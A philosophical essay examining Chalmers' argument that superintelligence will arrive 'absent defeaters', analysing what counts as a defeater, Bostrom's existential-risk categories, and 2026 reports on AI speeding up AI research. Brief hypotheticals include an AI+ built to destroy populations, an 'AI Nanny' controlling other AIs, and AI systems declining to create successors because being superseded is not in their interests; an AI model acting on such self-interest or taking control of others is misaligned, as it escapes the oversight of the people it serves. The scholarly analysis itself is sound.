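# Defeaters to the Singularity: Could Extinction, Collapse or Regression Prevent Superintelligence?

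## Chalmers' argument that there will be superintelligence

The singularity, or intelligence explosion, is a hypothetical process in which each generation of intelligent systems builds a more intelligent one, until there are machines far more intelligent than any human. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) put the case for it as an explicit argument, concluding that there will be such machines within centuries, "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war that wipes out the industry behind computing.

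That qualification leaves open whether a catastrophe will come first. The philosopher Jesse Prinz, commenting on the article, suggested that humanity might destroy itself by ordinary means, such as weapons or environmental damage, before any singularity. Chalmers answered "Perhaps so, perhaps not" in *The Singularity: A Reply*, his 2012 response to 26 commentaries, and was content with the limited conclusion. To judge whether a catastrophe will come first, one needs to know what the argument establishes and over what period.

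### Good's reasoning

The statistician I. J. Good set out the basic argument in a 1965 paper, where he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can, those machines could design even better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". He also claimed that human survival depends on building it early, and that someone would more likely than not build it within the twentieth century (organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*).

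Good's date was wrong, which does not by itself undermine his reasoning, but he also jumps from what the machine could design to what would "unquestionably" happen. A machine that is able to build a better machine may not be motivated to, or may have no factory left to do it with. Chalmers' clause about defeaters covers this gap. Good also assumes that each generation will bring a sizeable improvement, and Chalmers makes that a separate premise.

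### AI, AI+ and AI++

Chalmers sorts machines into three grades. AI is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. (Everyday usage is looser and applies "AI" to every chatbot. Where the difference matters, "human-level AI" is the phrase for Chalmers' lowest grade.) The argument then runs:

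1. Before long, absent defeaters, there will be AI.
2. Soon after there is AI, absent defeaters, there will be AI+.
3. Soon after there is AI+, absent defeaters, there will be AI++.

Conclusion: before too long, absent defeaters, there will be AI++.

Chalmers calls these the equivalence, extension and amplification premises. Each applies only if there are no defeaters, so a disaster could stop the progression at any stage, whether before anyone builds human-level AI or later, when machines are already designing machines.

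The argument assumes that very different systems can be compared by intelligence. Chalmers grants this for simplicity and judges intelligence by behaviour alone. This sets aside the objection, which he credits to John Searle and Ned Block, that a machine might behave intelligently without having a mind. A machine that produces superintelligent science will transform the world whether or not it has a mind. Readers who doubt that intelligence is a single thing can substitute a narrower capacity, such as programming ability. The argument then requires that systems with more of this capacity can build systems with still more, and that the abilities people care about rise along with it. An explosion in programming ability would matter much less if the ability to do science did not improve too.

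### Why centuries

Chalmers stipulates that "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. The conclusion's "before too long" is the sum of one "before long" and two "soon afters", so it also means within centuries, perhaps with an extra century.

These are very long periods compared with other predictions of a singularity. Vernor Vinge, the science fiction writer who introduced the term, said in 1993 that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030, and in 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted a singularity in 2021, an estimate he later dropped. Chalmers distrusted the methods behind such dates. Some extrapolated from the growth of computing power, but he thought the bottleneck was software, because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Others relied on estimates of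 when a human brain could be copied in a computer, which he believed most neuroscientists found too optimistic. He was also cautious because one AI method after another had begun with confident predictions and ended in disappointment. Allowing centuries rather than decades made his claim conservative, and he thought that was still soon enough to be interesting.

In his 2012 reply, Chalmers gave what he called "seat-of-the-pants estimates" of how brain simulation would progress. By 2100, simulations would capture individual brain cells and their connections very well. He allowed another century to capture the remaining details of the neurons' internal structure and the brain's overall architecture, and one more for the body and its surroundings.

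Chalmers thought "within years" would also have been a reasonable meaning for "soon after". Once there is AI+, the designers are machines running on hardware much faster than a brain, so the later steps should take less time than the first.

Extending the window for building AI from decades to centuries makes it more probable that somebody succeeds, but it also leaves more years in which a war or a pandemic could stop them. Chalmers' qualifications exclude this second effect from his premises. An estimate of whether there will actually be superintelligence has to include it, and the risk is far greater over three hundred years than over thirty.

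### The support for the premises

Chalmers offers two arguments for the equivalence premise. One is that the brain is a machine, meaning a system of law-governed parts, and that humans will before long be able to emulate it, simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its patterns of behaviour. An emulated human brain would be AI. Critics have attacked every step. Some, such as Roger Penrose, hold that no computation could reproduce human thought. Chalmers replies that the artificial system need not be an ordinary computer, and that if the brain exploits some exotic physical process, engineers can exploit it too. The objection he takes most seriously is that behaviour is partly driven by something nonphysical that nobody can reproduce. He is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, but sees little evidence for one that strong.

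The other argument starts from evolution, which produced human-level intelligence without foresight. Humans have foresight, so they should be able to produce it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected that intelligence may evolve on very few planets. Observers would still only find themselves on those planets, so the fact that intelligence evolved on Earth is poor evidence that it is easy to produce. Chalmers took this objection seriously enough that in 2012 he gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role and relied mainly on emulation to support the premise.

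Brain emulation still has a long way to go. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) describes large advances since 2008, including several complete wiring diagrams of the adult fruit fly brain. But no method has recorded the individual signals of more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, and inferring what a neuron does from its wiring "remains an unsolved challenge". Such findings are evidence against emulation within a decade or two, but much weaker evidence against it within the next three centuries. The premise also needs only one route to work, and most of the progress has come from machine learning, another route Chalmers listed.

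The extension premise depends on an extendible method, one that people can easily improve so that it yields more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible. Chalmers observes that "if we have better sex," it does not follow that the babies will be geniuses. Emulation has the same problem, because copying a brain more exactly does not make it more intelligent. It could still help indirectly, since emulated researchers on fast hardware might find an extendible method sooner. Machine learning looks extendible from the start, since a better learning algorithm or longer training produces a better system. Anyone who rejects the premise would have to say that humans are at or near the upper limit of possible intelligence, or that human ability to create intelligence stops exactly at the human level. Either would be a strange coincidence.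 This premise seems the safest of the three, given that AI is coming out of machine learning.

The amplification premise makes Good's reasoning precise. Call the first AI+ AI₁ and its creator AI₀, and let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. Suppose every system in the series can create one that exceeds it by at least δ. Then, absent defeaters, AI₁ creates AI₂, AI₂ creates AI₃, and after enough steps the series reaches superintelligence. The supposition rests on the *proportionality thesis*, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

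The argument depends on gains in intelligence not shrinking too quickly from one generation to the next. Suppose superintelligence is a hundred times human intelligence, on whatever scale makes sense of such a figure. If each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than its maker, 49 generations are enough to reach it. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, intelligence keeps rising but never gets more than about 21 percent above where it began.

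Chalmers regards diminishing returns of this kind as perhaps the most serious obstacle within the theory of the intelligence explosion. His main reply is that small differences in design ability seem to have large effects. He suggests that the difference between Alan Turing and an average person is modest on any broad scale, yet Turing could design a computer while the average person would design nothing important. He adds that the thesis only has to hold for one class of systems, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. This fairly narrows what he has to show, but the Turing example is weak support. Turing had colleagues and a century of mathematics to draw on, and one case shows little about what happens at the fortieth generation. Chalmers wrote in 2012 that the success of his arguments may depend largely on this thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that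 none of the commentators had addressed it.

If the thesis is false, the amplification premise fails even in a peaceful and prosperous world. Diminishing returns would mean that the capacity for ever greater intelligence was missing. This is a structural obstacle, which the qualification about defeaters does not cover.

### Chalmers' expectations and AI in late 2026

In 2010, Chalmers wrote that he would be surprised if human-level AI arrived within three decades (before about 2040). His credence that it would exist before 2100 was "somewhere over one-half".

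Slightly more than half of those three decades have passed, and AI has come further than that forecast suggested. The nonprofit evaluator METR rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take human testers. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. METR's original plot showed task length doubling every four months, and the update found some abilities still growing exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The models' judgement lags behind, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful. AI also does a growing share of the work of building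 new AI. *Anthropic says its chatbot Claude is taking over the work of building* (Waldvogel, Washington Post, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude led about 26 percent of the company's research and development tasks in September, up from zero in February, always under some human supervision. METR examined Anthropic's internal data between mid-August and late October and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, as *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and that METR only tentatively credits AI with about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most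 of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on most heavily.

These figures are the closest available measure of proportionality, and they suggest that speeding up researchers' work does speed up progress, but much less than proportionally. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, roughly estimates that researchers' labour must speed up tenfold to double the pace of progress. Progress comes from more computing power and better algorithms, so if computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Easy discoveries also run out sooner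 at the higher pace, which raises the estimate to ten. The acceleration has not yet stopped, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent more of it, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Humans are still involved in the research, however, whereas Chalmers' third premise is about machines that design their successors themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, says "We are not there yet" about such machines.

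## What Chalmers means by a defeater

Chalmers' conclusion makes an exception for defeaters, so its strength depends on what counts as one. Chalmers stipulates that a defeater must prevent intelligent systems from "manifesting their capacities to create intelligent systems". To manifest a capacity is to exercise it. For example, a sleeping pianist has the capacity to play the piano but is not manifesting it.

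Chalmers's examples of defeaters are disasters (such as nuclear war), disinclination and active prevention. People, or the machines that succeed them, might decide that a singularity would be bad and stop the research. He did not think the study of AI itself could rule out such events, though he allowed that one might argue about their likelihood on other grounds.

Epistemologists use "defeater" differently, to mean a reason to give up a belief. For example, if someone believes a wall is red because it looks red, learning that a red lamp is shining on it gives them a defeater. Shulman and Bostrom's objection to the evolutionary argument is a defeater in this sense, because it weakens the argument but would not slow the development of AI. A nuclear war, by contrast, could prevent superintelligence without weakening Chalmers' reasoning.

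### From "can" to "will"

Chalmers explains the stipulation in a footnote. He assumes that people who have the capacity to do something will do it if they are sufficiently motivated and their circumstances are reasonably favourable. If they have the capacity and still do not do it, the defeater is either motivational, meaning that they were not motivated enough, or situational, meaning that their circumstances were unfavourable, as they are after a disaster.

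Chalmers puts this principle in a footnote, but his argument depends on it. The premises of the emulation argument, for instance, establish at most that humans will be able to emulate a brain and that an emulated brain would be AI. To conclude that humans will emulate one, he relies on what he calls a definitional claim, that systems manifest their capacities when there are no defeaters. He uses the same claim to infer that each machine in the series will build a more intelligent successor because it is able to. At each stage he therefore has to argue only for the capacity, since its exercise follows if there are no defeaters.

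The principle is too strong as a general claim about abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) reports the philosopher Alfred Mele's distinction between simple and intentional abilities. Someone who has just rolled a six with a fair die had the simple ability to do so, but no control over the result. Even a motivated person with a good die and a flat table cannot roll a six on demand. If building superintelligence depended on luck in this way, it might not happen even with the capacity, the will and the right circumstances.

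Chalmers's principle holds up here because he allows a long period. If the chance of success is 2 percent every year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one success over two centuries is 98 percent. The principle is much less reliable for predicting superintelligence within a decade.

### Obstacles that are not defeaters

Chalmers says a singularity requires self-amplification, correlation and manifestation. A capacity is self-amplifying if the proportionality thesis holds for it. It must also correlate with abilities that people care about, and somebody must use it. He calls failures of these requirements structural, correlation and manifestation obstacles, respectively, and defeaters are the manifestation obstacles.

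A structural obstacle means that no capacity of the right kind exists. Examples include an upper limit on intelligence and diminishing returns, which the philosopher David Thorstad has since argued for. Chalmers also considers that a series of small improvements could get stuck on a local peak, a design that every small change makes worse even though much better designs exist. He thinks this is unlikely to stop progress for good, because there are an enormous number of ways to vary a design and designers can jump to a promising region some distance away.

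A correlation obstacle arises when one ability grows explosively but few other abilities grow with it, which makes the explosion uninteresting. Chalmers says it is an open question how strongly abilities are correlated, but he suspects the correlations will be strong enough to avoid this obstacle, partly because a brilliant designer that lacks some skill may still be able to build a system that has it.

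One way to tell a defeater from other obstacles is to imagine removing it. The builders would have gone ahead if there had been no war or if the government had repealed its ban, but a limit on intelligence would remain even with peace and money.

A defeater can arise on the way to AI, AI+ or AI++, but the requirements for stopping the process change at each stage. Before human-level AI exists, the process depends on human engineers and the industry that supplies them, so a defeater only has to stop them. Later, machines can do this work too, so a defeater has to stop them as well, and the machines' motives and the damage they might do start to matter. Chalmers could not rule out that a global war or a nanotechnological accident would end technological progress before AI or AI+. The accident he mentions is "gray goo", a runaway mass of microscopic machines that copy themselves using whatever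 material they find. He also could not rule out that artificial systems would cause such disasters themselves.

Chalmers was less worried about resources. Most feedback loops in nature run down because they lack energy or a similar resource, and an intelligence explosion might do the same. But he thought that foreseeable energy supplies would probably last for many generations of AI+, and that AI+ would probably find new ways to exploit energy. He said much the same of money and other social resources.

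Chalmers was inclined to regard manifestation obstacles as the most serious of the three kinds, and he thought motivational defeaters were the most likely, though he added that it is far from obvious that there will be any defeaters at all. His ranking gives little support to those who expect catastrophe to come first, because catastrophes are situational defeaters. He thought that if something does prevent superintelligence, it will more probably be that everyone chooses not to build it, or that some people stop others from building it.

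### Disinclination and prevention

Chalmers offers little argument for ranking motivational defeaters first, and some of his own material counts against it. When he discussed the singularity with cadets and staff at West Point, someone asked whether the American government might try to prevent AI or AI+ because of the danger. The consensus was that it would not, because that would only make a foreign power more likely to get there first. Chalmers added that one might even expect an arms race. By the same reasoning, the American government would see AI+ as risky but Chinese AI+ as far riskier.

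A conversation at West Point is weak evidence about what governments will do. The reasoning is stronger, but it applies only to a country acting alone. If rival powers could check that the others had stopped too, prevention would no longer give any of them the lead. The argument is therefore a reason to doubt that one country would impose a ban, but it doesn't rule out an international ban.

Chalmers thought it entirely possible that people would try to prevent AI or AI+ by legal, financial or military means, but he doubted whether they could sustain the effort indefinitely.

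Disinclination is even more fragile. It works as a defeater only if practically everyone who has the capacity shares it, since one willing laboratory is enough to continue the work. Chalmers notes that a believer in the singularity might make a similar argument about machines, that motivational defeaters cannot last because a single AI+ that greatly values creating greater AI+ would make a singularity inevitable. He concedes that this may well be right if such a system is the first AI+. But if other AI+ systems already exist, they may be able to control it, and superintelligence may still be prevented.

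The order of arrival matters just as much for the "AI Nanny" proposed by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, an AI+ that would monitor the world and prevent anyone from building further AI+ until people understand the risks better. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers took the idea seriously, but he argued that a nanny is much harder to build than an ordinary AI system of the same intelligence. By the time a nanny exists at one level, an ordinary system will probably exist at the next level up, and the nanny will be obsolete. An enormous coordinated project might avoid this, but if a single rogue group broke away before the nanny was finished, the world could be worse off than if nobody had tried.

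Chalmers may have ranked motivational defeaters first because AI+ systems might decline to create successors. Humans might have designed them to decline, or they might be intelligent enough to see that being superseded is not in their interests. They might also be able to stop everyone else from creating successors. None of this depends on governments cooperating, so the West Point reasoning does not apply. Chalmers acknowledges that it does depend on guesses about the motives of systems that do not exist yet.

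Since Chalmers wrote, people have begun to call publicly for active prevention. In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had once predicted a singularity by 2021, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares. They argue for an international ban that governments would enforce by military means if necessary. A month later the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk nonprofit, released a *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. They define superintelligence as systems that significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. This is closer to Chalmers' AI+ than to his AI++, so the prohibition they want would stop his series at an earlier stage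 than the term "superintelligence" suggests.

A call for a ban is not yet a defeater. Calls to slow down continued in 2026, but Chan and Huamani reported that Anthropic was speeding up anyway. Even an effective ban on the Institute's terms might only delay superintelligence, because it would end once its two conditions were met. Whether a delay counts as a defeater depends on how long it lasts.

It is also unclear whose motivation counts, because Chalmers' footnote describes one agent and the world contains many. When the police close a laboratory, the researchers still want to continue, so for them the police are an unfavourable circumstance. Chalmers nevertheless classes active prevention as motivational, because he counts contrary motivation as well as missing motivation. This makes sense for humanity as a whole, where the obstacle is what people want.

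The distinction between the two kinds of defeater makes less sense for a case suggested by Jesse Prinz. He argued that if a singularity is likely, then we are probably simulated beings ourselves, and our superintelligent creators will probably destroy us before we become a threat to them. Chalmers treats this as a catastrophe, though it would be as deliberate as any ban. He also doubts that it would happen, because he expects most simulations to run unobserved, millions at a time, so that their makers can collect the statistics at the end. The distinction is only a convenience, and no premise depends on exactly where the line is drawn.

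### Three hard cases

The number of deaths an event causes is a poor guide to whether it is a defeater in Chalmers' sense. Suppose a pandemic kills every human after AI systems can run their own power stations and factories, and those systems go on designing successors until there is superintelligence. No defeater has occurred, because Chalmers' definition covers artificial systems as well as human ones, and the artificial ones are still using their capacity to design successors. Chalmers also imagines a "singularity bomb", an AI+ whose main goal is to destroy the planet or some population, and which builds ever more intelligent systems with the same goal until one succeeds. A lasting shortage of chips, by contrast, could be a defeater even if it killed nobody.

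Now suppose that nobody dies and the AI+ systems refuse to build successors. This is a motivational defeater, provided that nobody else builds them. Humans built the first AI+ and might be able to extend their own methods a little further. On a common analysis of ability, which the encyclopedia's entry on the subject sets out and then criticises, someone is able to do a thing if they would do it if they tried. By that analysis, a machine that would succeed if it tried has the capacity to build successors, even if its designers have made it unable to want them.

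The hardest case is one in which the ores and fuel run out. Engineers without materials may have lost the capacity itself, and if so, the shortage is not a defeater, because there is no capacity left for it to block. In the footnote, Chalmers admits a "blurry line" between circumstances that prevent a capacity from being used and circumstances that mean it was never there, and he says resource limits could fall on either side.

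Philosophers who study dispositions make a similar distinction. A disposition is a property such as fragility, which a glass has even if it never breaks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes two ways to interfere with a disposition. A glass wrapped in packing material is still fragile, but the packing *masks* its fragility by blocking the process through which a blow would break it. A *fink* instead removes the disposition just as it is about to be triggered. The standard example is a device attached to a live electrical wire that senses when a conductor is about to touch the wire and makes the wire dead just in time.

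An enforced ban on AI research is a mask because it leaves the engineers, chips and knowledge in place, so the research could resume the day the ban ended. A safeguard that erased an AI system's design skills the moment the system began work on a successor would be a fink. Nuclear war doesn't fit neatly into either category. It might remove the capacity by burning the chip factories and killing the people who know how to run them, but it would do so whether or not anyone was about to use that capacity.

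Taken strictly, Chalmers' wording fits masks best, since preventing people from manifesting a capacity suggests that they still have it. But his leading example of a defeater is nuclear war, which he describes as setting back our technological capacity, so he must have a broader idea in mind.

The literature on abilities distinguishes general abilities from specific ones. A trained tennis player who is miles from any court and has no racquet has the *general* ability to serve but not the *specific* ability, which also requires the means and the opportunity. Chalmers' "capacity" has to be general. If it were specific, having it would require favourable circumstances, so every disaster would remove it and there could be no situational defeaters. Engineers who survive a war but have no chips still have the general capacity, but not the specific one.

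This definition still misses two cases. Two generations after the war, nobody may remember how to make a chip, in which case the general ability has gone too. And nobody yet has the general ability to build superintelligence, so a war next year would prevent people from acquiring it rather than from using it. The definition therefore has to refer to time. A workable version counts an event as a defeater if, before it happened, people or machines had the general ability or were on course to acquire it, and would have used it had the event not occurred.

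On this version, running out of ore is a defeater if there was once enough and people wasted it or a war put it out of reach. It is a structural obstacle if the Earth never held enough for the computers that superintelligence requires. The difference matters for judging Chalmers's argument. If the shortage is a defeater, his conclusion survives because it makes an exception for defeaters, but if there was never enough ore, one of his premises is false. Chalmers says that the blurry line between the two will not matter much for his purposes, and he is right as far as predicting the future goes, because there is no superintelligence in either case.

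### Does the clause make the argument trivial?

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument in New York in 2009. When an audience member asked what a defeater was, Chalmers answered, as Pigliucci understood him, that it was pretty much anything humans or nature could do to obstruct the development of AI. Pigliucci objected that with a definition this broad, and no classification or analysis of defeaters, the argument amounts to "X is true (unless something proves X not to be true)".

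This may have been a fair complaint about the talk, but Chalmers includes the classification in the article, published the following year, and replies to the charge there. He says he does not define a defeater as anything that would prevent a singularity, and agrees that such a definition would make the conclusion nearly trivial. Pigliucci's formula also confuses the two senses of the word. Something that *proves X not to be true* is a defeater in the epistemologist's sense, and Chalmers' clause makes no exception for those. If someone proves that the gains in intelligence must shrink to nothing, Chalmers is wrong, and he cannot rescue his claim by calling the proof a defeater.

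A parody that Chalmers recounted in 2012 shows why the definition matters. At a discussion in Berkeley, a teacher in the audience noted that Good's reasoning might also apply to teaching. If a superteacher is one who surpasses every existing teacher, and teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, then a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". If a defeater is whatever prevents the outcome, the claim that this will happen "absent defeaters" is automatically true, because something must have prevented the explosion in any world without one. On Chalmers' definition, the claim can be false and quite possibly is. He doubts that we can train a superteacher, or that a teacher who is 10 percent better will turn out pupils who are 10 percent better, since the limits of the human brain may bring diminishing returns. None of these problems is a defeater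 on his definition, so any of them could make the claim false even with the "absent defeaters" clause.

Philosophers of science have long disputed clauses of this kind. *Ceteris paribus* is Latin for "other things being equal", and it qualifies many laws outside fundamental physics, such as the law that prices rise when demand rises and supply stays the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) describes a dilemma. These laws have exceptions, so they are false without the clause, but adding it seems to make them empty. Earman and Roberts (1999), in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, illustrate the dilemma with the law about prices. One can add that no natural disaster or sudden outbreak of irrationality interferes with the market, but the list of possible interferences has no end. If one instead writes "so long as nothing interferes", the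 law risks becoming trivial. Natural disasters and outbreaks of irrationality resemble situational and motivational defeaters, so Chalmers' conclusion is open to the same suspicion.

A claim can have an open-ended list of exceptions and still be meaningful. *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?*, by the philosopher Marc Lange, begins with the rule that only aristocrats became commissioned officers in the eighteenth-century British navy, unless the man was an aristocrat's protégé, or there was fraud, or he had shown special gallantry as a common sailor, "or something like that". The examples give a reader a fair idea of what else would count as an exception.

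Lange contrasts such clauses with mere excuses, using an example that the encyclopedia quotes. A runner boasts of being able to run a four-minute mile and after each failure announces a new exception, such as "not on this track" or "not on sunny Tuesdays in March". It soon becomes clear that the boast committed the runner to nothing. Chalmers' clause is more like the navy rule than the boast, because he gives examples in advance and explains in the footnote what they have in common.

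Someone could still abuse the clause. Suppose that in 2400 there is no superintelligence, and a follower of Chalmers insists that something must have interfered. The philosophers Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey compare a *ceteris paribus* clause to a cheque, and hold that it is good only if the person who invokes it can explain each exception by some factor for which there is independent evidence. The follower could meet this condition by pointing to the ruins of the chip factories, or to a treaty and its inspectors, but not by citing only the absence of superintelligence.

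Critics have shown that this test is too easy to pass. Earman and Roberts apply it to the absurd law that all spherical bodies conduct electricity, other things being equal. The law passes because whenever a sphere fails to conduct, its molecular structure explains why, and there is independent evidence about that structure.

Chalmers' claim is better off because his definition accepts an explanation as an excuse only if it concerns what the builders wanted or the circumstances they were in. An explanation based on the builders' own limits, for example that no human was capable of designing such a machine, corresponds to the sphere's molecular structure. Under Chalmers' definition, that explanation refutes the claim instead of excusing it.

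The defence works only if there is an independent way to tell whether a capacity is present, which is a question for the philosophy of dispositions. Lipton (1999), in *All Else Being Equal*, proposed that some *ceteris paribus* laws describe stable dispositions, which are present whether or not anything interferes. Someone who specifies the force of gravity on a body makes a definite claim, even without knowing what other forces may be acting on it. Chalmers' argument can also be read as a claim about a disposition, namely what humans and their machines have the capacity to build. *Can Capacities Rescue Us From Ceteris Paribus Laws?* describes the appeal to dispositions as one of the major attempts to keep such laws from meaning only that every F is G "unless not".

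Lipton himself raises the best objection to his proposal and calls it Hume's revenge. To call a glass fragile is to say that it would break if someone dropped it, other things being equal. The disposition was meant to explain the clause "other things being equal", but describing the disposition requires the same clause. Chalmers' version of the clause is "reasonably favourable circumstances". If these are simply the circumstances in which people would succeed, then Pigliucci was right after all, because saying that people have the capacity to build superintelligence means only that they would build it in any situation in which they would build it.

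Lipton replies that people plainly do mean something by "fragile", although no one can list every condition under which a fragile thing breaks. Such words get their meaning partly from clear examples, partly from theory and partly from how the world is divided up. This reply helps less with superintelligence, because no one has seen a superintelligence being built, whereas everyone has seen fragile things break. Developers regularly replace one AI model with a better one, but these examples tell us little about building a superintelligence.

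The better remedy is to define favourable circumstances without mentioning the outcome. The definition could require, for instance, that industry and trade continue at roughly today's level, that researchers can get chips, electricity and money, and that nobody stops them. Chalmers would then be wrong if these conditions lasted for three or four centuries, with many capable people trying throughout, and there was still no superintelligence. A defender also could not count a structural obstacle, such as the difficulty of the design problems, as an unfavourable circumstance. So his answer to the charge of triviality holds, although it depends on the phrase "favourable circumstances", which he left vague.

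The *ceteris paribus* clause gives no assurance that circumstances will be favourable. Chalmers never says that superintelligence is what normally happens or that a defeater would be a rare exception, though his conclusion would imply this if *ceteris paribus* meant "normally", as some philosophers read it. The encyclopedia's entry on *ceteris paribus* laws mentions the statement that no tyre blows out provided that nothing interferes, which a driver could accept without knowing how often tyres blow out.

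## Extinction, collapse, regression and stagnation

Extinction, collapse, regression and stagnation cover most of what people mean when they say that civilisation may fail before it builds superintelligence. Some of these outcomes would last far longer than others.

*Extinction* is the death of every human being. It ends AI development permanently, unless machines can already carry on alone.

In a *collapse*, most of the world loses large-scale government, industry and trade, but some people survive. The survivors could not build advanced AI, but their descendants might, so a collapse stops the work only for as long as rebuilding takes. Bostrom (2009) observes in *The Future of Humanity* that every collapse in history was local, and that other advanced societies could continue where the failed ones left off.

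*Regression* is a lasting fall in what a society is able to make. It usually comes with a collapse, but it can also happen while government and trade continue. Vernor Vinge described a possible cause, which he called "The Machines Stop", in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, a lecture to computing specialists. In this scenario, semiconductors fail everywhere, perhaps because of an attack with electromagnetic pulses. Vinge considered semiconductors a single point of failure because nearly all modern equipment contains them, and he wanted to encourage hobbyists who work without them. Regression affects AI only if the lost ability is one that AI needs, such as making chips rather than supersonic airliners. People would have to relearn how to make chips before AI research could continue.

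*Stagnation* is a long period in which technology neither advances nor is lost. It could end quickly, because nobody has to rebuild anything, but it could also be very stable. It need not be a catastrophe. It need not even be a defeater, because if progress stops when the design problems are too hard, the obstacle is structural.

### Delay and blocking

A blocking catastrophe keeps anyone from building superintelligence within the period under discussion. The same war can therefore block superintelligence over one period and only delay it over a longer one. Ray Kurzweil predicted a singularity around 2045. Suppose he was right about the normal pace of progress, but a war in 2035 delays chipmaking, and AI with it, by sixty years. Superintelligence would then arrive in about 2105. Kurzweil's forecast would be false, but Chalmers' "within centuries" would still be true, even without his clause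 about defeaters.

More generally, suppose superintelligence would otherwise arrive in year *T*, the catastrophe delays it by *D* years, and the period ends in year *H*. The catastrophe blocks superintelligence within that period if *T* + *D* is later than *H*, so the later superintelligence would otherwise arrive, the shorter the delay needed to block it. If "within centuries" means by 2310, three hundred years after Chalmers' article, then an expected arrival in 2045 allows for 265 years of delay, and it would take five setbacks of sixty years to block it. An expected arrival in 2280 allows for only thirty years of delay, so one such setback would be enough.

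The delay is hard to estimate, partly because "sets chipmaking back sixty years" could mean either that recovery takes sixty years or that engineers in 2035 are left with the technology of 1975. In the second case, they might recover much faster than their predecessors advanced, because they would know that it can be done. Vinge made this point about collapse in general in a Wired interview, *The Singularity With Vernor Vinge* (2012).

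### Bostrom on permanent loss

The philosopher Nick Bostrom is mainly interested in losses that last forever. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted such outcomes into four groups:

- In a *bang*, intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster.
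- In a *crunch*, human life continues but can never develop into "posthumanity", a condition that technology has radically changed. Permanent stagnation is a crunch, and so is a collapse from which nobody ever recovers.
- In a *shriek*, people reach some form of posthumanity, but only a very narrow part of what would be possible and desirable.
- In a *whimper*, a posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses almost everything that people value.

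An existential catastrophe need not block superintelligence. Bostrom's "bangs" include a badly programmed superintelligence that kills everyone, which can happen only after superintelligence has been built. He also counts a worldwide dark age as an "endurable" risk, provided it is temporary, but one lasting five centuries would block superintelligence for the whole of Chalmers' period. An estimate of existential risk therefore can't be used as the probability that catastrophe comes first, because it includes disasters that superintelligence causes and leaves out long collapses that eventually end.

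In a later article, Bostrom considers whether technology could level off permanently somewhat above its present level, and finds this unlikely. The laws of physics seem to permit a posthuman condition. If reaching it is merely difficult, and people can divide the work into feasible steps, they will succeed, though it will take a long time. Progress would stop permanently only if every route, through biotechnology and nanotechnology as well as AI, required enormously complex systems that tolerate no errors and that engineers cannot test part by part.

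People might also decide to stop. Bostrom replies that enough people would have to want this, that no country or underground movement could continue, and that the decision would have to hold for tens of thousands of years. It also could not depend on something like worldwide mind control, which might itself change the human condition so much that the result would count as posthuman.

These are good arguments against permanent stagnation, but they are much weaker over a few centuries. If the feasible steps take eight hundred years, Chalmers is wrong even though Bostrom is right. A ban need only last until 2310 to block superintelligence for the whole of Chalmers' period. That would still be a remarkable political achievement, but a far smaller one than the permanent ban needed to refute Bostrom. The barrier also need only affect the technologies that lead to superintelligence, so biotechnology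 could keep advancing.

### The technological completion conjecture

Bostrom also proposes the technological completion conjecture, which says that if efforts at scientific and technological development "do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The order of research doesn't matter in the long run, because a neglected capability will eventually arrive by an indirect route, or general progress will make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. The conjecture implies that people will one day be able to build superintelligence if it is possible and research continues.

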